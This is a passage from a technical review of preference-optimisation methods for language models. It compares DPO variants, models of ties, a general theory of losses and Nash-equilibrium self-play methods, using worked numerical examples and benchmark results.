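SimPO already achieved most of AlphaPO's lead over DPO in the two ArmoRM experiments, so that part of the lead came from the averaging, the margin or the lack of a reference policy, not from the new shape. AlphaPO also has one more setting than SimPO, which Gupta and colleagues tuned separately for each model. This extra tuning could account for some of a gain as small as 0.4 or 1.3 points.

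### Ties

The link function is easier to replace than the penalty. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that DPO's formula for the difference in rewards comes from the RLHF objective alone. The Bradley-Terry model, which supplies the link function, enters only afterwards, so another model of preferences can replace it.

Chen and colleagues wanted a model that allows ties, because developers often discard pairs of responses that are similar in quality. The Llama 3 team, for example, used only pairs in which annotators had rated one response better or significantly better than the other. Two old extensions of the Bradley-Terry model can also use the discarded pairs. In both, d is the difference between the two responses' scores.

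In the Rao-Kupper model (1967), judges can't perceive small differences, so they declare a tie unless the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold t. The first response wins with probability σ(d − t), the second with probability σ(−d − t), and the remaining cases are ties. In the Davidson model (1970), the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. Chen and colleagues chose settings under which equally good responses tie half the time. A score difference of 2 then gives the following predictions:

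| Model | Better response wins | Tie | Worse response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 88% | n/a | 12% |
| Rao-Kupper | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| Davidson | 53% | 39% | 7% |

Davidson's model agrees with Bradley-Terry about the decisive verdicts, 88% of which favour the better response. Under Rao-Kupper that share is 94%.

When either model replaces Bradley-Terry in DPO, a win pushes the margin up and a tie pulls it towards zero. A pair that everyone labels a tie therefore has a finite best margin, but a pair whose only label is a win still has no finite best margin.

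The team tested this on translation and on Reddit summaries. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a near-tie. Adding the near-ties to the training data for ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, made the results worse at almost every level of divergence from the reference policy. The trained policy also stayed closer to the reference, as expected, because the best margin for a true 50–50 preference is zero.

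With the near-ties labelled as ties, the two new models avoided this drop in quality and still kept the policy closer to the reference. A developer could therefore use ties to restrain training without discarding data. But the ties came from the translation metric or, for the summaries, from DPO's own margins, and people may call two answers equal for other reasons.

SimPO's loss has the same form as the Rao-Kupper probability of a win, with γ as the threshold. This form assumes that annotators could declare ties, but SimPO never trains on ties, which makes the margins larger. If annotators prefer one response 88% of the time, DPO settles at a margin of 2, while the same loss with γ = 1 settles at about 2.9.

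### A general theory

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper mostly by researchers at Google, investigates how far all three parts can change at once. Its main tool is the proper loss, which is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

Zhou and colleagues start with the penalty. A developer who trains in several rounds uses the policy from one round as the reference for the next. They require this policy to be the best possible starting point for the next round, whatever rewards that round uses. The penalty must therefore come from a proper loss, which makes it a Bregman divergence. For a convex function φ of the response probabilities, the divergence is the height of φ at π above its tangent at π_ref.

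Let G(y;π) be the slope of φ at π with respect to the probability of response y. If every response keeps some probability, the best policy satisfies

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = [G(y₁;π) − G(y₁;π_ref)] − [G(y₂;π) − G(y₂;π_ref)].

The unknown constant has cancelled again. For KL, G is log π(y|x) plus a constant, and the formula gives DPO's log-ratios.

These penalties differ from those of f-DPO. With an f-divergence, the reward depends on the ratio π/π_ref, while with a Bregman divergence it is the change in some function between π_ref and π. KL belongs to both families because log(π/π_ref) equals log π − log π_ref. But most f-divergences are not Bregman divergences, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover f-DPO or χ²-preference optimisation.

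KL also has a practical advantage, because its loss for each response depends only on that response's probability. In general, G(y;π) can depend on the probability of every possible response, which nobody can compute for text. Zhou and colleagues extend a theorem that goes back to the 1950s. If there are more than two responses and the loss for each depends only on its own probability, a proper loss has to be logarithmic, which makes the penalty KL.

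One way round this is to treat each response as a separate yes-or-no question, whether the policy writes this response or some other, and add up the losses. G(y;π) then depends only on the probability of y. With logarithmic losses it becomes the log-odds, log(π(y)/(1 − π(y))), which ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) uses as its score. For a response of 100 tokens, π(y) is so small that the log-odds and log π(y) are practically equal. The difference matters for ORPO because it averages the log-probability over the response's tokens before computing the odds.

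For the link function, Zhou and colleagues start from axioms about how people choose, and they allow people to abstain. Their example is a voter who would rather not compare two candidates for a keynote talk because they are so different. The most important axiom is that preferences combine consistently. If A beats B at least as often as A′ beats B′, and B beats C at least as often as B′ beats C′, then A must beat C at least as often as A′ beats C′.

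An older version of this theory needed an unlimited supply of options. Zhou and colleagues use lotteries instead, each of which shows one of two responses at random. They prove that if people's choices satisfy the axioms, there is a utility u for each response and a strictly increasing function F such that

P(y₁ beats y₂) = F(u(y₁) − u(y₂)), with F(d) + F(−d) ≤ 1.

If the sum is less than 1, the rest is the probability of abstaining.

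Zhou and colleagues' main theorem is that for any final loss that strictly falls as the margin grows, and any strictly increasing link function, there is a proper loss that produces the combination. A proper loss for a yes-or-no outcome has two halves, one for each outcome. The proof takes the chosen loss as one half and constructs the other to match. The chosen loss doesn't have to be convex, which surprised Zhou and colleagues because the standard theory of proper losses leads to convex ones. But it must keep falling, which rules out IPO's squared loss because that rises again once the margin passes its target.

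They conclude that developers can choose a loss without thinking about the model of human choice. They also fit SimPO's target margin and length normalisation into the theory. Adding a constant to one half of a proper loss leaves it proper and shifts its link sideways, which gives the target margin γ. To account for length, they look for the single probability that best summarises a response's token probabilities. If KL divergence measures the fit, this is the geometric mean, whose logarithm is the average log-probability that SimPO uses. Another divergence gives a correction proportional to length, as in a variant of DPO by Park and colleagues.

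### Does the theory deliver this freedom?

The cancellation is valid whenever every response has nonzero probability, so the penalty can be changed in that case. For responses with zero probability, Zhou and colleagues add a term to the utility that depends on both the penalty and the reward. The formula then works, but it no longer describes people who choose by reward alone.

Abstention is a bigger problem, because the axioms as stated seem to forbid it. Under one of them, people never abstain between two copies of the same lottery. Suppose a lottery shows response A or response B with equal chance, so that two copies of it show different responses half the time. If people sometimes abstained between A and B, they would sometimes abstain between the two copies, which the axiom rules out. The same argument works for any two responses, so F(d) + F(−d) must always equal 1.

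Applying that axiom only to single responses would allow some abstention. But F(0) would still have to be one half, so people could never abstain between two equally good responses. SimPO's margin and both models of ties make F(0) less than one half, so none of them would satisfy the axioms. The tie losses still work, because Chen and colleagues derived them without these axioms.

The main theorem is also limited, because it guarantees only that the chosen loss is one half of a proper loss. Training uses that half for both outcomes, since either response may be the winner, so the resulting loss is guaranteed to be proper only if the two halves mirror each other, as they do in DPO.

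The exponential loss, e^(−margin), shows the difference. Suppose annotators follow Bradley-Terry and prefer one response 88% of the time. Training with this loss settles at a margin of 1, which the sigmoid converts to a 73% preference. The theorem's proper loss has another half, a straight line, that would move the margin to the correct value of 2, but training never uses it. The error is mild here, because DPO would reach the same policy with β twice as large. But a developer still can't ignore the choice model when picking a loss.

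Zhou and colleagues tested one non-convex loss. It follows the exponential loss for most margins but levels off at a constant a when the margin is very negative, which limits how much a mislabelled pair can affect training. They trained Gemma-2-2B on UltraFeedback for 200 steps and compared its answers with those of a model trained with the exponential loss. Averaged over two runs, the win rates were 44.6% for a = 10, 54.5% for a = 6 and 53.0% for a = 3.

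They describe this as a toy experiment, and it didn't include ordinary DPO. Of the three losses, the one with a = 10 is closest to the exponential loss, so its win rate should have been closest to 50%, but it was the furthest away. Chance differences between training runs may therefore be as large as the effects.

This loss also makes the problem of infinite margins worse. Under DPO, a pair's best margin is infinite only if all its labels agree. With a = 3, it's infinite once 69% agree, because the loss on the disagreeing labels stops growing. The threshold is 90% for a = 6 and 96% for a = 10.

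Whatever we use for the three parts, choices still depend on a difference in utility, so no version can express cycles or the earlier example with 60% for all three pairs. A new loss also doesn't help if the network can't express the true reward, which is the problem AuxDPO addresses.

### Do the variants work better?

Papers that introduce a new variant usually report that it beats DPO, but comparisons by other researchers have found much smaller differences. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* compared several variants trained on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and found no overall winner. For models that were already instruction-tuned, DPO did well at following instructions, while IPO was stronger on difficult maths and science questions.

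Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned the methods more carefully. They gave every method the same training stages and added a β to those that lacked one, such as ORPO. For each method, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates. They used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, checked the results on Mistral-7B, and tested mathematical reasoning with Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters. Once tuned, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. Changing the score from DPO's log-ratio to ORPO's log-odds made little difference.

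Performance did depend on whether the loss compared the two responses. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend on the difference between the two scores. Pointwise losses push the preferred response's score up and the other's down, regardless of the gap between them. The pairwise methods did better, mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this advantage to biases in the data that vary from prompt to prompt.

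DPO's derivation suggests why a pointwise loss would work poorly. The term that depends only on the prompt cancels when the loss compares two responses, but not when it scores each response separately. In the first section's example with three responses, the correct implicit rewards were −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. The middle response's reward should be slightly negative even though it beats the worst response 73% of the time, so a pointwise loss that pushes every winner's score above zero would make that reward too high.

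Li (2026) compared more variants in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* but tuned them less. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on its own solutions to school maths problems, using DPO and 19 alternatives with five runs each. Li then tested some of the methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of new problems solved after training with each of a selection of the methods.

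| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | not tested |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | not tested |
| IPO | 52.4% | 81.4% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 83.9% |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | not tested |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 85.8% |

After a correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. The data don't establish Li's conclusion that changing the loss is worth about one percentage point. Even ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not significant, so the experiment could easily have missed real gains of two or three points. A software bug also made many runs ignore their random seed. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with identical training loss, which makes the reported spread between runs hard to interpret.

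SimPO's poor result may be due to Li's settings, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. Because SimPO averages over tokens, the rewards of the two responses can differ by 0.5 only if the typical token in the preferred response is about 150 times as likely as the typical token in the other. The loss therefore weights every pair almost equally throughout training, as did the unlikelihood training that failed in the original DPO experiments.

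At 7 billion parameters, SimPO had the same settings and came first. Part of its lead came from formatting, because the test counted an answer only if it was in the expected form. SimPO scored 4.9 points lower under a more lenient rule for finding the answer. The larger model was also trained with small adapters instead of by updating all its weights, although Li found that this made little difference at 3 billion parameters.

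The choice of method also mattered much less on tasks other than the training task. Li tested five methods on models with 1.5 billion parameters, including supervised fine-tuning and a form of reinforcement learning. Their scores differed by 19 points on the school problems, but by only half a point on competition maths and about as little on tests of general reasoning.

It makes sense that methods so different on paper often give similar results. When training starts from the reference policy, every margin is zero, and any smooth pairwise loss that uses DPO's log-ratios moves the weights in the same direction. At that point the losses differ only in the size of their gradients, which a change of learning rate can offset. The directions diverge later, as some margins become large. In a short run that the developer stops at the best checkpoint, these differences may have little time to affect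 the result.

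## What do methods without a single score gain?

Methods without a single score can produce a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, even when preferences form a cycle. DPO doesn't guarantee such a policy. It's less clear whether these methods produce better models. In the most detailed test so far, their models won more comparisons but wrote longer answers, and they did worse after an adjustment for length.

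### Preference as a game

These methods replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first. Developers can train it on the same labelled pairs as a reward model, but its probabilities don't have to come from scores.

Without scores, there may be no best response, so training needs a different goal. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues set up a game between two policies. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that annotators prefer its response. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. At an equilibrium of this game, both players can use the same policy, which wins at least half of its comparisons against any other. A theorem von Neumann published in 1928 guarantees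 that such a policy exists, as long as policies can randomise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first posing the learning problem this way.

### An uneven cycle

Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. The equilibrium policy writes A with probability 1/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 4/7. Against this mixture, A wins

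(1/7 × 0.5) + (2/7 × 0.9) + (4/7 × 0.3) = 0.5,

and so do B and C. Each response's share is proportional to the lead in the comparison between the other two, which is 20 points for A, 40 for B and 80 for C.

DPO gives a different answer because it ranks responses by their average win rate, or Borda count. If annotators compare every pair equally often, these rates are 60% for A, 55% for C and 35% for B. The fitted scores therefore put A first, 0.14 above C, and B last, 0.55 below C. The table compares several policies, assuming the reference policy produces each response a third of the time.

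| Policy | A | B | C | Win rate against the reference | Win rate against its strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 57% | 30% |
| Always C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 53% | 40% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 80% | 0.1% | 20% | 56% | 34% |
| Equilibrium | 14% | 29% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| Equilibrium with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 28% | 20% | 52% | 52% | 46% |

If the goal is to beat the reference model that training started from, A is the right answer. The equilibrium is a poor one because it only ties with the reference, as it does with everything else. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 use this standard, since they compare a model with one fixed opponent. The equilibrium is better when nobody can predict the opponent, since a rival that always wrote C would beat DPO's policy 66% of the time.

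Neither standard fully captures what a user wants. Someone who gets B from the equilibrium policy would prefer A nine times out of ten. If the model must give everyone the same answer, C has the best worst case, because it never loses more than 60% of its comparisons.

A's first place under DPO also depends on how often B appears in the data. If B makes up less than 2/7 of the sampled responses, C overtakes A. The equilibrium doesn't change, because the preference between two responses doesn't depend on how often annotators compared them. Munos and colleagues note that a preference model trained on limited data can still be less accurate on rarely compared pairs.

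### Differences without a cycle

The two approaches can disagree even when preferences contain no strict cycle, and capable AI judges rarely produce one. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. At equilibrium, the policy always produces A, because A beats every alternative. DPO ranks B first, because B's average win rate is 70% and A's is 55%.

Whether that's an improvement depends on whether a narrow majority should decide. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy always produces A, whether A's majorities are 51% or 99%. The policy also doesn't account for how much people care, so it would go wrong in the same way as DPO in the college-admissions and archive-search examples. Gölz and colleagues' theorem shows that Nash learning has the lowest possible worst-case loss of average utility, but that loss can still be large.

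Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium suits a diverse population better than RLHF does. In their example, three groups each care about only one pair of responses, and their combined preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of people, the equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities of 32%, 34% and 34%. RLHF always produces the same response, and a slight change in the groups' sizes makes it switch to another. But this contrast depends on leaving out RLHF's KL penalty. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, DPO would make the most likely response only about 30% more likely than the least likely one.

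Maximising average reward and maximising win rate can favour different policies even if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy class forces the first response to be twice as likely as the second. Mixing the first two gives an average reward of 0.73, while always writing the third gives 0.69. But annotators prefer the third response to the mixture 50.5% of the time. The second response's high reward counts in full towards the average, but it adds less to the win rate because a response can't win more than 100% of its comparisons.

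### Adding the KL penalty

Munos and colleagues also study a version in which each player pays a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. This game has exactly one equilibrium, π*, and it satisfies

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(P(y beats π* | x)/β) / Z(x).

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept economists introduced in 1995 for players who choose better options more often but not always.

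The formula is the one for the best RLHF policy, with a response's win rate against the policy itself in place of its reward. IPO instead uses the win rate against a fixed set of alternatives. So β log(π*/π_ref) still gives every response a single number, as it must for any policy. But these numbers no longer have to predict the result of each comparison, only match how well each response does against the policy as a whole, which can change during training.

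### Self-play, step by step

The equilibrium appears on both sides of that formula, so finding it takes repeated rounds. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), by Wu and colleagues, is a practical method, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* describes a close relative called General Preference Optimization (GPO). One round of GPO works as follows:

1. Sample K responses to each prompt from the current policy, π_t.
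2. Use a preference model to estimate the log-odds that each response beats each of the others. Average these for each response, counting a comparison with itself as zero, to get ŝ(y).
3. Train a new policy π_θ on the same responses to minimise (log(π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − ŝ(y)/β)².
4. Make the new policy the current one and start again.

SPPO uses average win rates in step 2 instead of average log-odds.

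The exact target in step 3 would also subtract the logarithm of a sum over all responses. In DPO this kind of term cancels because the loss compares two responses, but GPO's loss treats each response separately. GPO sets the term to zero on the grounds that average scores are close to zero near the equilibrium, which is harder to justify early in training.

In the uneven cycle, with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the average scores are 0.45 for A, −0.60 for B and 0.15 for C. An exact first round moves the policy to 48% A, 17% B and 35% C. The neglected term is 0.09, so ignoring it has little effect here. Now that A is common, C has the highest average score, so the second round favours it. Once C is common enough, B has the highest average score, and then A again.

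The policy may therefore keep circling the equilibrium instead of settling on it. The guarantee for GPO applies to the average of all the policies so far, which comes within order 1/√T of the equilibrium after T rounds, assuming bounded scores and perfect training in every round. But developers would normally release the last policy, and keeping every earlier one to average them would take a lot of storage.

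GPO's equilibrium also differs slightly from the original one, because GPO uses log-odds as payoffs. For the uneven cycle, it puts 12% on A, 25% on B and 64% on C, and a policy that always wrote B would beat this mixture 52% of the time.

Munos and colleagues designed their algorithm, Nash-MD, so that the last policy converges. Its opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference. To form it, Nash-MD raises each policy's probabilities to a power, multiplies them and rescales. It then increases the probability of responses that do well against this blend. After T rounds, the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium to the current policy is at most

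8/(β²(T+1)).

At β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of 0.1 would take about 8,000 rounds. The theorem also requires an exact update to the probability of every response. For language models, Munos and colleagues use policy gradients and blend the two models one token at a time, so the opponent differs slightly from the theorem's. Raheja and Pochhi's survey mentions EGPO, which uses extragradient steps and whose last policy also converges. Munos and colleagues say that Online IPO, which applies the IPO loss to fresh pairs from the current policy, approximates the same equilibrium. So a loss built on one score per response can also approximate that equilibrium, if training keeps updating what the score is measured against.

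### Responses as vectors

A preference model that reads two responses together has to run once for every pair. Its verdict can also change when the order of the two responses changes. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* avoids both problems with the General Preference Model (GPM), which turns each response into a vector and computes the log-odds from the two vectors. With two-dimensional vectors (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), the log-odds that the first response wins are

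a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the order in which they are compared can't matter. If every vector has the same second number, the formula reduces to a difference in scores, which is the Bradley-Terry model. But the vectors can also represent a cycle of preferences. For example, (1, 0) for A, (0, 2.20) for B and (−0.18, −0.85) for C give the uneven cycle's preference rates of 90%, 60% and 70%.

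With enough dimensions, GPM can fit any table of preference probabilities between 0 and 1. The practical version scales every vector to length 1 and multiplies the contribution of each pair of dimensions by a factor that depends on the prompt. With these changes, fitting the uneven cycle takes four dimensions instead of two.

On four sets of artificial cycles, GPM predicted every preference correctly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. Three of the reward model's four scores were around 62%, although the paper's abstract likens the model to random guessing. No single ranking can agree with more than two of the three preferences in a cycle of three, so the reward model could score at most about 67%. The test confirms that vectors can represent cycles, which the algebra already implies.

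GPM also did better on RewardBench. With Gemma-2B as the base model, average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3%, but with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 it rose only from 90.6% to 91.9%. GPM's scores are the best of four vector sizes for each base model. Its ability to represent cyclic preferences probably doesn't explain the gain, because RewardBench consists of separate pairs with one correct answer each and doesn't test for cycles. The extra dimensions may make the model easier to train.

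*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on GPM by separating the part of a preference that scores can express from the cyclic part. In the uneven cycle, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 3.45. Subtracting a third of that sum from each leaves preferences that scores fit perfectly, with A first, C second and B last. A developer could then decide how much weight to give the cyclic part.

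### Do the trained models improve?

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* used both kinds of preference model to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds. The table shows the final win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 23% with or without the adjustment for length.

| Training method and size of preference model | Raw: Bradley-Terry | Raw: GPM | Length-adjusted: Bradley-Terry | Length-adjusted: GPM |
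|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion parameters | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| SPPO, 8 billion parameters | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| GPO, 2 billion parameters | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| GPO, 8 billion parameters | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

Models trained with GPM had higher raw win rates than those trained with the Bradley-Terry model in every comparison, but lower win rates after adjusting for length. Their answers were between 17% and 65% longer. The paper suggests that GPM may reward thorough answers that cover several aspects of a question. That's possible, but the model with the longest answers, trained with GPO and the larger GPM, scored 7.5 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.0 before training and 8.3 with the Bradley-Terry model. With a version of GPO that corrects for length, the adjusted win rates after one round were almost equal, at 45.6% with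 GPM and 45.5% with Bradley-Terry.

Munos and colleagues trained summarisation models on Reddit posts and used a large language model, PaLM 2, to compare them. The three best versions of Nash-MD beat an RLHF baseline in 52% to 60% of comparisons, while plain self-play won 49%. They say the experiment wasn't meant to show that either approach is superior, since the two relied on different learned judges and a fair comparison would be difficult. For the same reason, they didn't tune the methods heavily. One result supports choosing the opponent carefully. The model that trained only against the starting policy beat that policy 94% of the time, less often than any of the others did, and lost to the RLHF model 85% of the time. Perhaps it had little left to gain once it was winning nearly every comparison.

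Neither experiment includes DPO with fresh responses in each round, the most important comparison here. Swamy and colleagues' experiments suggest that when a Nash method beats ordinary DPO, it may do so only because of the new data. A fair test would give both methods the same prompts, number of samples and judge. It should also report how often the judge's preferences among those samples form cycles, which would help show where any gain came from.

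*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps GPM but replaces GPO's regression with policy gradients on fresh samples. It also computes a separate learning signal for each part of the vector instead of averaging everything into one number per response, so that the parts stay distinct during training.

### Preferences that no policy can match

Some people want a model's answers to reflect the spread of opinion, so that if 60% of people prefer A to B, the model writes A 1.5 times as often as B. No policy can do this for every pair in the uneven cycle. A would have to be 9 times as likely as B, B 1.5 times as likely as C, and C 2.33 times as likely as A. These ratios would have to multiply to 1, because each answer's probability is multiplied in once and divided out once, but they multiply to 31.5.

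A policy can match preferences in this way only if they follow the Bradley-Terry model, with log π(y|x) as the score. Giving up the single score doesn't remove this limit, because a policy still has only one probability for each response. A Nash equilibrium isn't designed to match preferences anyway. If 60% prefer A to B and there are no other responses, the equilibrium policy without a penalty always produces A.

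Some other goals can't be expressed by a reward function but still have a best policy. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, give the example of avoiding an unacceptable event. Any policy with some chance of causing the event ranks below every policy with none, and the safe policies are ranked by expected utility. No ordinary reward can express this, because a large enough benefit would always outweigh a small enough chance of the event. They prove that optimal policies can exist for such goals. Nash learning can't express this goal either, because it averages over pairs of responses and a sufficiently rare event hardly changes the average.

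### Costs and weak points

A pairwise judge needs 300 comparisons to cover 25 responses to one prompt, or 600 if it checks both orders. GPM needs only 25 evaluations, so the amount of computation is a weaker objection to it. Both approaches still need new responses in every round, whereas DPO can train on a fixed dataset.

Nash methods are especially difficult to train on a fixed dataset. Huang and colleagues showed that data covering only the equilibrium policy isn't enough, because ruling out a better policy requires information about every possible challenger. Nash methods therefore need either a steady supply of human labels or a preference model that remains accurate on responses it hasn't seen. The survey of RLHF notes that Munos and colleagues' analysis assumes a known preference model.

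An error in that model can change the equilibrium considerably. If it estimated that B beats C 45% of the time instead of 60%, C would appear to beat both alternatives, and the equilibrium policy would produce C every time instead of 57% of the time. The KL penalty makes such changes less abrupt, but also moves the policy away from the unpenalised equilibrium.

The equilibrium can also change in a way that would be hard to explain to users. Suppose A improves, so that it beats B 99% of the time instead of 90%, and nothing else changes. A's share of the equilibrium policy then falls from 14.3% to 12.7%. B is the only response that beats C, and it now loses to A more often, so B is riskier and the policy shifts towards C.

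Finally, the guarantee depends on the model randomly sampling its answers. If a developer sets the sampling temperature to 0, the model always gives its most likely response, which here is C, even though B beats C 60% of the time. Randomness is normal for chatbots and may be welcome for a request such as a poem, but it's harder to defend when two people ask the same medical question and one gets an answer that most people would consider worse than the other's.
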